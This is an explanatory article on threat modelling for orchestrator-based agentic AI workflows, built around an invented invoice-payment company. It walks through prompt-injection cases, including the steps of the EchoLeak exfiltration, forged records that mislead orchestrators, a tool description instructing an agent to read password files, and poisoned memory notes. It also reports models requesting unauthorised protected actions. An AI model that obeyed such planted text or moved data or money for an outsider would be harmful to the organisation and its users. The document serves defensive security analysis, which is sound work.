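# Threat modelling for agentic AI workflows: testing what happens when the central agent errs or is hijacked

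## What an agentic workflow is and what its threat model must answer

An agentic workflow is a business or technical process in which AI agents choose and carry out at least some of the steps. For example, an accounts department might use agents to read incoming invoices, decide what to do with each one and pay those that pass their checks. Often a single agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, hands parts of it to other agents (the workers) and combines their results. Threat modelling, a practice from software security, means working out in advance what can go wrong in a system, by accident or by attack, and what to do about it. The central case for an agentic workflow is that the orchestrator makes a mistake or an outsider gains control of it, and the workers keep following its instructions.

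### From language model to agent

Every such agent is built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. It answers a request by predicting one word after another. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot look up a supplier or move money.

The software around a model makes it an agent. This software, called scaffolding or a harness, gives the model a list of tools, such as a supplier database search or the payment system, with a description of each. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then generates its next step with that result included in its input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes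 this cycle as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and lists invoice processing among its uses. It does not count a fixed chain of model calls, whose order a programmer has set in advance, as an agent, although errors can cascade through a fixed chain too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition and uses a working description based on the use of external tools.

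At each step, the model has only the text that the software gives it, up to a maximum length called the context window. An agent's "memory" may be only the contents of this window, or it may be a separate store of notes that the software retrieves when they seem relevant. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may lose track of earlier instructions as the window fills, and a false note in the store can mislead the agent on a later, unrelated task. The software also picks each word partly at random, so the same invoice, submitted twice, can lead to different actions.

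The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email the agent opens as one body of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent reads, so that it treats them as orders. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, traces the weakness to an old problem in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. If the agent reads supplier emails, an attacker can inject instructions by sending one, without needing a password.

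### Why the orchestrator matters most

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) describes the orchestrator arrangement as a popular pattern in industry. The central agent breaks down a task, assigns the pieces to workers that have their own tools, and merges the results. Only the orchestrator has a view of the whole system, and each worker has no information that the others exist. According to the paper, this arrangement makes oversight clearer but creates a single point of control that has to stay reliable.

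Errors pass in both directions between the orchestrator and its workers. The orchestrator may build on a worker's mistake, and it sends its own mistakes out as instructions to workers that, as Reid and colleagues point out, generally cannot see the full task and so have little basis for objecting. An orchestrator can also act beyond its own permissions. Even without access to the bank, it can make payments if it can tell a payment worker what to pay. Its effective authority, meaning everything it can do directly or through other agents, may therefore be much wider than the access specified in its design document.

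Some experimental evidence supports putting the central agent first. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) compares what happens when different members of a multi-agent system turn malicious, using a standard set of harmful requests. The rate of harmful outcomes was 19.50% with no malicious agent and 52.83% when the malicious agent was the one that combines the others' analyses. A single malicious analyst raised the rate by less. Each arrangement had only one run, and the test concerned harmful answers, not payments or permissions, so the evidence is only suggestive.

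*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) reports an experiment relevant to the orchestrator's role as a reader of other agents' reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which can start helper agents, had to answer 180 questions about fictional facts from a store of 35 files. Five of the files were forged to support a wrong answer, while the genuine record stayed in place. The forgeries could be recognised because they predated the record they claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record carried.

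When the orchestrator, Claude Opus 5, read the files itself, it flagged the missing provenance in all 180 runs and adopted the false answer once. When it had to rely on a report from Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper and weaker model, it adopted the false answer in 75 runs. Delegation alone did no harm, since the orchestrator never adopted the false answer when its helper was as strong as itself. One reason for the errors was that the weaker model's reports mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of the 180 runs, but the orchestrator still adopted the false answer in 21 of those 96.

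But a strong orchestrator is not always safe when it does its own reading. In OpenAI's Codex, the other product that Wang and Mannby tested, a simpler forgery, a plain notice of correction, fooled the orchestrator working alone in 172 of 180 runs.

### The four questions of threat modelling

The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Practitioners usually organise the work around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what shall we do about it, and did we do it well enough? The questions come from Adam Shostack, a security consultant who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and refined their wording between 2006 and 2014.

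Answering *What are we building?* requires a picture of the system, in any form that lets people agree on what it contains. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, now prefers "What are we working on?", because "building" suggests that a team must analyse everything at once, including the parts it finished long ago. He wants each team to examine its own piece and is wary of ever larger views of a system, because they produce a smaller share of actionable findings.

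That advice is harder to follow when a workflow has an orchestrator. Reid and colleagues mainly warn that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. The team that owns an email-reading agent may test it thoroughly and never learn that, three steps later, its output decides where money goes. A sensible compromise is to limit the threat model to one orchestrator and everything it can command, and leave the rest of the company's software for later.

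The question *What can go wrong?* is deliberately broad. Shostack wants answers from executives as well as engineers, and he has little patience for debates about what counts as a "threat". The Manifesto lists too much attention to adversaries among the habits that undermine threat modelling. Both points apply to agentic workflows, because an orchestrator can pay the wrong supplier even when no adversary is involved.

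Shostack gives four kinds of answer to *What shall we do about it?* You can reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Removing it can mean doing without the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom support that option in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They ask organisations to consider simplifying or abolishing low-value repetitive processes before automating them, and to carry out threat modelling when they plan a deployment.

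Practitioners disagree slightly on how to word the question *did we do it well enough?* The Manifesto asks whether the job was "good enough", which encourages beginners. Shostack keeps "a good job" because the softer "good enough" draws attention away from long-run results, such as whether later tests and incident reports turn up fewer problems. A fairly direct way to check an orchestrator's threat model is to make the orchestrator fail under controlled conditions and compare the results with the model's predictions.

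At a minimum, the threat model for this kind of system must list the ways the orchestrator can fail and the exposure from each failure, meaning the data, money, systems and people it could affect before someone stops it. It must also give the detection time, which runs from the first wrong action until someone recognises it as wrong.

The answer should also address time, which none of the four questions covers, because an agent keeps working while a problem goes unnoticed, and the exposure grows with every further action. The six agencies caution that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring and that hallucinations, plausible statements with no basis in fact, may slip through as a result. Many of these failures are silent, meaning they raise no error message or alarm.

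### An invented example: paying supplier invoices

A hypothetical company, whose figures are also invented, pays its suppliers through an orchestrator and four workers. The email reader opens incoming messages and extracts the invoices. The supplier-records worker looks up the supplier's identity and bank account. The invoice-matching worker compares the invoice with what the company ordered. The orchestrator uses their reports to decide whether to pay. If it decides to pay, it instructs the payment-preparation worker, which calls the payment tool.

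| Feature of the invented workflow | Value |
|---|---|
| Invoices processed in an 8-hour working day | 400 |
| Average invoice | $2,000 |
| Largest payment that goes out without approval | $5,000 |
| Most calls the payment tool accepts | 600 an hour |
| Payments that a clerk rechecks | a random 5% |
| Reconciliation of accounts with suppliers | every 20 working days |

The example leaves out payments above $5,000, which go to a person. The first two rows describe an ordinary day. When something goes wrong, the payment tool's limit caps how fast money can leave. The clerk and the reconciliation are the company's two routine chances to discover the problem.

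The set-up resembles a scenario, also hypothetical, in the six agencies' guidance. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the workflow and, through the agent, alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted party with wide powers that someone with fewer powers exploits. The logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays discovery. The guidance recommends agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a strict reader could conclude that the invented company should not let agents pay invoices at all.

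### Flawed output and hijacking

Suppose the company's money goes to the wrong account. One possible cause is flawed output, which is a wrong plan, instruction or result that the orchestrator produces with no attacker involved. For example, it might confuse two suppliers with similar names. The other is hijacking, in which an outsider's text or data causes the orchestrator to use its legitimate permissions to pursue the outsider's aim. For example, an email might contain a line telling the software to treat the attached invoice as approved and send the payment to a new account.

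The two cases can look identical from the orchestrator onwards. The payment worker receives a well-formed instruction from the agent it serves. The amount is below $5,000, so no person reviews it, and the payment tool accepts the call because the credentials are genuine. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) make a similar point from the perspective of the user who suffers the loss. They use "security" for concerns about adversaries and "safety" for all unacceptable outcomes, including those caused by benign errors. They argue that a failure of either kind can cause the same financial damage.

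Failures without an attacker also occur outside the laboratory. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Its user had wanted a class but had not explicitly approved either step.

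Because errors and hijackings share a downstream path, one map of exposure and one set of detection estimates can serve for both, at least as a start. They need different preventive measures, since a filter that looks for hidden instructions does not stop an agent from confusing similar names. Hijackings may also take longer to discover, because an attacker can choose amounts and timing to avoid notice.

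The border between error and hijacking is also less sharp than the definitions suggest. The forged files in Wang and Mannby's experiment looked like records and contained no instructions. Explicit instructions to automated readers, the classic form of prompt injection, failed everywhere the two researchers tried them. In the invoice workflow, the equivalent would be a forged notice that a supplier has changed banks, with no instructions to the software. The orchestrator would still be doing its job, paying a real invoice, but using false information. This case belongs with hijacking because an outsider planted the information to obtain the money, but a company that tests only for hidden commands will miss it.

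## How the work differs from conventional software risk analysis

A company that already assesses the risks of its software may ask whether agents call for anything different. The answer involves two separate comparisons, one between methods (risk analysis and threat modelling) and one between systems (conventional software and agentic workflows). An analyst who confuses the two can mistake an old gap in the method for a new property of agents.

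### Risk analysis and threat modelling

Risk analysis starts from what an organisation could lose. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, written for US federal agencies, describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and its likelihood. An analyst at the invented company who expects two fraudulent invoices a year, at $2,000 each, might compare the expected annual loss of $4,000 with the price of an extra check.

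Likelihood is usually harder to estimate than impact. NIST's guide bases the likelihood of an attack on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets, and the likelihood of an accident on historical and other empirical evidence. A workflow that went live last month has almost no history, so any likelihood an analyst estimates for it is close to a guess.

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27005. According to ANSI's summary, *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, the standard is based on identifying assets, threats and vulnerabilities, and its 2022 edition introduced risk scenarios. That edition also contrasts two approaches. PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications* explains that in the event-based approach, analysts survey the whole threat landscape and set the severity of a scenario, while in the asset-based approach they work out in detail what could happen to each asset.

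Threat modelling looks for ways a design can fail, before anyone knows how often it will. For example, an analyst might ask how a stranger's invoice could reach the bank and which check would stop it. The result is a list of such paths and proposed design changes, and it may contain no probabilities.

Threat modelling overlaps with conventional software risk analysis. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) call the version in their NIST draft, *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a form of risk assessment. For an agentic workflow, it makes sense to look first for the paths by which an error or hijack could cause harm and estimate likelihoods afterwards, because a path that nobody has noticed will be missing from the risk table.

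### STRIDE and the data-flow diagram

Threat modelling for agents is usually compared with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of attack. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues present it in *Threat Modeling* as Microsoft's way of finding design flaws. The analyst starts with a data-flow diagram, which maps how information moves through a system. Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, lists the diagram's elements as processes (running code), data stores, data flows and external entities (people or systems outside the one under study). Microsoft added trust boundaries, dotted lines that mark where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

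In a version of the invoice system with no agents, a supplier emails an invoice. An intake program reads it and saves it in an invoice store. A payment program retrieves it and sends a payment order to the bank. The supplier and the bank are external entities. One trust boundary lies between the supplier and the intake program, and another between the payment program and the bank. The analyst then goes through the six STRIDE categories.

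| STRIDE category | Example in the conventional invoice system |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A stranger sends an invoice in a supplier's name |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | Someone edits an account number in the invoice store |
| Repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove) | A clerk denies changing a record, and the program kept no log |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads the suppliers' prices |
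| Denial of service | A flood of junk invoices holds up the real ones |
| Elevation of privilege | A user who may only enter invoices gains the power to release payments |

Microsoft's *Security Briefs* advises teams to brainstorm first and, when they get stuck, to apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram. This is quick and thorough for individual parts, but a team can work through every element and still miss an attack that passes through several of them. STRIDE's categories also describe attacks, so they don't cover an honest mix-up between two suppliers unless the analyst adds it. NIST's guide, by contrast, counts human error and equipment failure as sources of threats alongside attackers.

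### The EchoLeak case

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security reported such an attack to Microsoft and named it EchoLeak. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chats and passing them to a language model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

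The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let it through. The attacker repeated the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email when the employee asked about one of those subjects, even if nobody had opened it.

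The retrieved email was placed in the model's input alongside the company's own material. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information from that input into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter did not recognise one link format. The employee's browser then tried to load the image automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address on request, which allowed the sensitive information to reach the attacker's server.

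*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real customers. The attack was therefore a research demonstration, although against a widely used product.

Schneider (2026) uses the case in *Threat modeling agentic AI* to argue that reviewing components separately is not enough. In his example, mailbox access is authenticated, retrieved content passes a filter, model access is restricted, and connectors to other systems have permission checks. He writes that "if you STRIDE each component, an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant". Applying STRIDE to the whole path would reveal information disclosure at once.

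The ticks are Schneider's illustration, not a record of what Microsoft's reviewers did. Ravia's account also weakens the claim somewhat by showing that several parts had faults of their own. A careful reviewer of the link filter could have noticed the missing format, and a reviewer of the Teams address could have asked why it fetched outside pages for anyone. But neither reviewer would easily have seen how much those faults mattered. A gap in the link filter is a minor defect as long as only employees influence Copilot's answers, but it becomes serious when a stranger's email can dictate part of an answer.

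Even the official scorers disagreed about the path. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, shows that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the harm had spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security domain, and the database's staff did not.

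### Six assumptions that agents weaken

EchoLeak worked partly because instructions and data arrived in the same text, whereas a well-built conventional program keeps them separate. For example, a programmer writes a database command in advance, leaving a slot for a supplier's name, and the database never reads what fills that slot as a command. Programs that skipped this precaution were open to attack, and adding it fixed them. Reddy and Gujral see no equally dependable fix for prompt injection, because natural language has no fixed format to check against. They suggest putting outside text between markers and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This may help, but the model receives the markers as text too.

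An analyst should therefore expect the separation to fail some of the time. It helps to list everyone who can write something that an agent will read, and then work out the worst that each of them could do with the agent's tools. Some are easy to overlook, such as the outside vendors who may have written the tool descriptions, which Schneider includes in *Every Component Passed Review*. His invented example is a tool for checking software packages whose description includes an instruction to read password files and pass their contents along for an "audit".

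In a variation described in the same talk, the vendor supplies a harmless description, waits for approval and changes it a week later. This undermines a second assumption, that a system that has passed a test will keep passing it. That is roughly true of conventional code until somebody changes the code. An agent's behaviour can change when a vendor edits a description, when the model's provider updates the model, or simply because of randomness in the model's choice of words. Ghosh and colleagues add that an agent's possible actions are not fixed in advance, which makes testing fundamentally harder.

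One successful run is weak evidence, so Schneider goes too far in concluding that unit tests "prove nothing". Instead of "passed", the analyst reports a rate measured over repeated runs (the section on hijacking deals with how many) and measures it again after any change to the model, instructions, tools or stored data. NIST's guide already warned that any risk assessment is valid only for a limited time. That time is shorter for agents, and some of the changes that end it happen outside the company.

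Software engineers also rely on faults to raise errors. If an invoice has no amount, a conventional program stops and reports the problem. An agent may fill the gap with a plausible figure, and the payment tool will accept it. According to Reddy and Gujral, a victim of EchoLeak would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Conventional programs can also produce wrong numbers without raising an error, so the difference is one of degree. Later sections give measurements of how often agents fail silently.

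The company's own records may show nothing either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A crafted email contained hidden instructions for the agent to search a Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's web address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software could have had no trace of it. For each harmful action, the analyst should therefore name a record that would expose it and a person who will check that record. If the invented company pays the wrong account, the record may be the supplier's own ledger, and the person may be the supplier, who calls about the missing payment.

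Trust boundaries on a data-flow diagram are fixed, but in an agentic workflow, stored text can carry unverified claims across them. In the invoice workflow, the obvious boundary is between the outside world and the email reader. Suppose the email reader passes on a supplier's claim to have changed banks, and the supplier-records worker saves it as a note. Two weeks later, the orchestrator retrieves the note along with the company's own records. The claim is now inside the boundary, though no one has verified it, and nothing in the text shows where it came from. Schneider gives the example of a summary written by one user on Tuesday that becomes input for another user on Friday. He also points out that two services that never call each other directly can exchange instructions through a third.

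It helps to trace the information as well as the components in the system diagram. The analyst labels each item with its original source and keeps that label when an agent summarises the item, stores it or passes it on. In the example, the bank details would stay labelled "claimed in an email" until somebody confirmed them with the supplier.

The assumption that parts fail independently is wrong when a single orchestrator plans every step. Suppose that handling an invoice takes five steps and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If instead the steps themselves never fail, but the orchestrator's plan is wrong 5% of the time and a wrong plan spoils every step, then all five are right 95% of the time and all five are wrong the other 5%.

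| | Independent errors | One shared plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each step, tested separately | 95% right | 95% right |
| All five steps right | 77% of invoices | 95% of invoices |
| All five steps wrong | 1 invoice in 3.2 million | 1 invoice in 20 |

Tests of the separate steps give the same score in both cases, and the shared plan produces more correct invoices. Its danger is in the bottom row, because the steps meant to catch each other's mistakes fail together. Suppose two checks each approve 5% of bad invoices. If they are independent, both approve 1 bad invoice in 400. If both rely on the same false supplier record, the figure can rise to 1 in 20.

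Ghosh and colleagues work out the risk of a whole system from the risks of its components, including how one failure amplifies another. In practice, the analyst looks for what the components share. For example, five worker agents may depend on the same plan, supplier database or underlying model. The analyst can then make that shared dependency fail and observe what happens to all five.

The last assumption is that the access list and code together show what a program will do, as they do in conventional software. An agent's access list shows only what it could do, and no code specifies which of those actions it will choose. The invented company normally receives 50 invoices an hour, but its payment tool accepts up to 600 calls an hour. The orchestrator's permissions don't distinguish normal work from making payments twelve times as often.

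Schneider illustrates the problem with an invented customer-service system. A triage agent reads messages from the public, and a transaction agent can change accounts and move money. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket, the triage agent passes it on in the normal way, and the transaction agent carries it out. A supervising agent logs the change as legitimate because every message followed the rules. The triage agent, the one most exposed to strangers, could therefore in effect move money. The analyst should assume that any sequence of permitted actions may happen, look for the most harmful one, and check whether narrower permissions for each task would prevent it.

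### How much is new

There is a strong case that agents need no new method. The vulnerability record for EchoLeak lists it under injection, a general category that long predates language models. In the blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral matched every step of the attack to existing categories. Several of these, including injection, broken access control and inadequate logging, come from a 2021 list of web application flaws by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. For each step they also found relevant controls in NIST's standard catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow.

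NIST's 2012 guide on risk assessment also anticipated some of the criticism of conventional methods. It states that analysing how several vulnerabilities could be exploited together is more useful than analysing them one at a time, and advises against pairing each threat with a single vulnerability. An organisation that followed this advice would already have been studying attack paths. On this reading, EchoLeak is evidence of poor practice more than of an outdated method.

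However, assigning a known attack to a category is easier than using the category to find an unknown one. Reddy and Gujral drew up their table after the discovery. Ravia argues that finer categories would lead to better defences, and compares the situation with "buffer overflow", a broad class of memory errors. Specialists could develop a specific protection against one type, the stack overflow, only after they had named it. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text directs a model to trusted data. His argument is reasonable, but he has a commercial interest, since his company developed a product to block such attacks.

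Schneider lists three things that STRIDE handles badly: text that influences an agent's reasoning much later, chains of cause and effect across several components, and harmful combinations of permitted actions. He still uses STRIDE for individual components, but adds scenarios that follow an attack through the system. He bases this approach on his experience of reviewing such systems and reports no trial comparing what teams miss with STRIDE alone and with his additions. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much his additions help. The same caution applies to catalogues written for agents, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, until they are tested in this way.

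Most of the differences across the six assumptions are ones of emphasis. Silent errors, shared causes of failure and misplaced trust boundaries all occur in conventional systems, but agents make them more common or harder to see. Conventional tests also go out of date, though randomness makes the problem worse. Two differences are more fundamental. First, nobody can yet reliably separate instructions from data in a model's input, as programmers can in a database query. Second, analysts have to observe an agent's choices, whereas they can read a conventional program to learn what it will do. This second difference is the main reason for simulating failures, which several later sections cover.

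Familiar controls carry over too, but they may need to be applied differently. Least privilege, the rule that nobody gets more access than the job requires, usually applies to users. Copilot complied with that rule in EchoLeak, because it could read only what the employee could read. But an outsider's email could make use of all that access, so the limit has to depend on where a piece of text came from as well as on who is logged in. According to Willison, a system is open to data theft if it combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out, and removing any one of them blocks the attack.

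Logging needs a similar adjustment. Investigators can explain a bad payment only if the log includes the emails and records the orchestrator read beforehand, as well as the actions it took.

Separation of duties is the accounting rule that the person who approves a payment should not be the one who makes it. The invented workflow does not satisfy this rule, even though one worker matches invoices and another prepares payments, because both take instructions from the orchestrator, which also decides whether to pay. The five agents therefore count as one party under the rule, and an independent second approval has to come from someone or something that the orchestrator cannot instruct.

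## Mapping the workflow and what the orchestrator can reach

Since the invoice company's five agents count as one party, the company needs to know everything they can do together. An analyst lists the parts of the workflow, draws the connections between them and follows these outwards from the orchestrator. This gives an upper limit on the harm that an error or a hijacking could cause before anyone steps in.

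### The inventory

The analyst lists six kinds of item, roughly in the order that information moves through the workflow, from incoming text to the records left afterwards.

| List every... | For each one, write down... | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| source of text the orchestrator reads, directly or through a worker | who can write to it | emails and attachments, supplier records, purchase orders, workers' reports, tool descriptions |
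| tool and credential | every action it permits, and who else uses the same login | mailbox, supplier database, purchase-order system, payment tool |
| memory store | who writes to it, who reads it, how long entries last | notes about suppliers |
| message path between agents | who can instruct whom, and what checks the message | orchestrator to each of four workers, and their reports back |
| human approval | what it covers, and whether the action waits for it | payments above $5,000 |
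| log | what it leaves out, and who reads it | the payment tool's record of calls |

Most of the work is filling in the middle column. OpenAI, in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that approving a familiar service is not the same as approving every action it offers. Searching tickets, changing records and administering the service carry different risks, even when one login permits all of them. If the mailbox account can read, send and delete, the entry should list all three, even though the email reader only reads. OpenAI also recommends assigning each capability an owner and rechecking it after updates, because a read-only connector may later gain write access.

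*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agentic systems, distinguishes actions that every designated approver must agree to from actions that any one of them can authorise. A purchase might need approval from the requester, the manager and the finance department, while any one senior clinician might be able to authorise an emergency exception. If nobody specifies the rule, the software may go ahead with one approval out of three, so the framework requires all of them unless the designer declares otherwise. The clerk who rechecks 5% of the invoice company's payments does so after the money has gone, so that check does not count as an approval.

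Some inventory entries will stay blank at first. In TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'*, the analyst John Burke suggests asking how much access agents have to core business software, data, infrastructure and the internet, and how much outsiders have to the company's systems, including its agents. He considers being unable to answer a significant risk in itself. A cautious threat modeller writes "unknown" in the inventory and assumes the access exists until somebody has checked.

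### Sorting the list into five zones

A long list is hard to review. At the Troopers 2026 security conference, Schneider presented a way to organise it by sorting the parts of an agentic system into five zones and giving each zone a level of trust.

Input surfaces are all the channels through which text arrives, and he gives them no trust. In the planning zone, where the orchestrator interprets its goal and chooses tools, he would not trust an instruction merely because it appears in the model's input. Tool execution covers the databases and the payment tool, and trust should extend only to the current task. He rates memory "uncertain" because an earlier session or another user may have written it. The last zone is messages between agents, where an agent deserves no more trust than the worst input it has read.

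That rule is demanding. The email reader reads messages from strangers, so the orchestrator should treat its reports as cautiously as a stranger's email. The payment-preparation worker should be equally cautious about the orchestrator, which has read those reports. Few companies design their agents this way, and the invented company has not.

The analyst then goes through each hand-off between zones. Schneider asks, for example, whether unchecked output from a tool can enter memory, and whether an agent exposed to strangers can direct one with high privileges, a connection he calls a trust bridge. In the invoice workflow, the email reader is the most exposed agent and the payment-preparation worker is the most powerful. The orchestrator connects them, even though they never exchange messages with each other.

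Human approvals and logs have no zone of their own in this scheme, so an analyst working only from the zones could miss them. MAESTRO's *Worked Example* defines its zones by level of trust instead. In its hypothetical system, three agents review code, set up servers and release software, and the human reviewers form a separate zone. But the agents share one zone, even though messages between them are among the riskiest crossings in the system. Neither scheme comes with a trial showing that teams who use it find more problems. Either is adequate as long as the six-part inventory is complete.

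### Following the connections

The analyst now turns the inventory into a directed graph, in which each person, text source, agent, memory store and tool is a point. An arrow goes from X to Y if X can instruct Y, operate Y, or write something that Y will read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar graph of users, agents, tools and document databases to monitor a system while it runs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authority in agent systems, describes research that measures an actor's "blast radius" by counting every resource the actor can reach in a graph of permissions.

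The calculation starts with a set R₀ that contains only the orchestrator. At each round, the analyst adds every point that an arrow from the current set leads to:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {Y : some X in Rₙ has an arrow to Y}

The process ends when a round adds nothing new. In the invoice workflow, the first round adds the four workers. The second adds what they use: the mailbox, the supplier database with its notes, the purchase-order system and the payment tool. The third adds the company's bank account, which is three arrows from the orchestrator even though the orchestrator has no login at the bank. The third round also leads back to the orchestrator's own later sessions through the notes.

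The same graph can also be traced backwards, from the payment tool through the payment-preparation worker, the orchestrator and the email reader to anyone who knows the company's email address. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) applies this idea to records of actual runs. Its auditing software starts from a suspicious event and traces dependencies back to a root cause, such as an untrusted input or a false entry in memory.

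An arrow means only that influence can pass along it. The simulations described later test whether errors weaken or grow on the way.

Simple arrows can also miss an action that needs two inputs at once. Suppose the payment tool requires both an invoice number, which only the invoice-matching worker can obtain, and a bank account number, which only the supplier-records worker can obtain. An analyst who draws an arrow only where one input is enough for the action will not connect either worker to a payment, even though an orchestrator that commands both workers has both of the numbers required.

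The solution is to write a joint rule, "A and B together give C", and add C as soon as A and B are both in the set. Spera (2026) formalises this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* and reports joint dependencies in 42.6% of 900 runs from two public collections of multi-tool tasks. He holds a provisional patent on the method, so he has an interest in it, and he acknowledges that security specialists have studied combined privileges for decades. His figure shows that joint dependencies are common in such tasks, but it doesn't measure how often they are dangerous.

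### Why the workers' permissions count

The payment-preparation worker's permissions count as the orchestrator's own, because the worker has little basis for refusing its instructions. The MAESTRO example contains another confused deputy. Text hidden in a code submission misleads the reviewing agent into sending an "approved" message, and the release agent then uses its own valid credentials to deploy malicious code.

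*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal version of Reid and colleagues' warning about combining safe agents. It constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input on their own but unsafe together. It also shows that a closed group of agents, seen as a whole, behaves like one bigger agent. In assessing exposure, the orchestrator and everything it commands therefore count as a single agent.

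An orchestrator can use any permission its workers have unless something outside its control can block that use. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws separate graphs for who can send messages, who can authorise an action and who can ask a tool to perform it. When given requests that lacked a valid authorisation, two of the models tested, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, still asked the tool for the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials respectively. The tool checked the authorisation itself and performed none of these actions.

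The zero results from how the researchers built the tool, so it is not evidence that the models were careful. It does show why a map should record requests and completed actions separately. The strength of a check at the tool can be measured by the minimum number of people who must sign, which is two if any two of three named people are required. This count is valid only if no signers share credentials, and two compromised signers can still authorise a false claim. The invoice company requires no signature below $5,000, so the orchestrator has the payment-preparation worker's full permission for those payments.

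Some designs try to make an agent less dangerous the further down the chain it sits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent passes on only part of its own permissions and what remains of a fixed budget for harm, the damage an attacker can do through a worker is limited by what was left at that point in the chain. The proof requires permissions to narrow at every hand-off, but in the invoice workflow they widen, because the orchestrator cannot reach the bank and its worker can.

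### Memory and later sessions

A memory store extends the graph across sessions. The monitor in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* clears its graph and the agents' contexts after each round of work, which keeps the monitor fast and reduces false alarms. An analyst estimating exposure cannot clear the graph this way, because a false note in the store remains after the round ends. The graph needs an arrow from each store to every later session and every other user or agent that reads it.

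If a supplier's unverified claim to have changed banks is saved as a note, it can misdirect later payments even after the company replaces the orchestrator. In one of Schneider's examples, a company's question-answering assistant retrieves a document planted by an attacker, and a cache then serves the same text to the next employees who ask. The inventory should therefore include who can delete a saved note or cached entry and how they would find it.

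### Effective authority and the design document

The design document for the invoice workflow lists read access to the mailbox, supplier records and purchase orders, plus use of the payment tool. An analyst who inspects the agents' accounts might find that they have more access than the document lists.

The supplier-records worker logs in to the database with a service account it shares with the clerks. The clerks need to update suppliers' bank details, so the worker can update them too. OpenAI advises against shared and long-lived credentials and recommends short-lived ones, each limited to a task and a particular resource. Sharing an account also makes the worker's edits look the same as the clerks' edits in the log.

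The email reader runs under the accounts department's mailbox and can therefore send email in the department's name, although no one decided that an agent should have this right.

The analyst also finds an agent that is missing from the company's register. The purchasing team built it to remind suppliers about late deliveries, and it reads the supplier notes before writing its emails. A false note can therefore lead to a misleading email, by a path the invoice team did not know about.

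These discoveries add three arrows to the graph. The most serious is the power to edit bank details, because it can redirect genuine payments. It could even redirect payments above $5,000 if the approver checks the amount and the supplier's name but not the account number.

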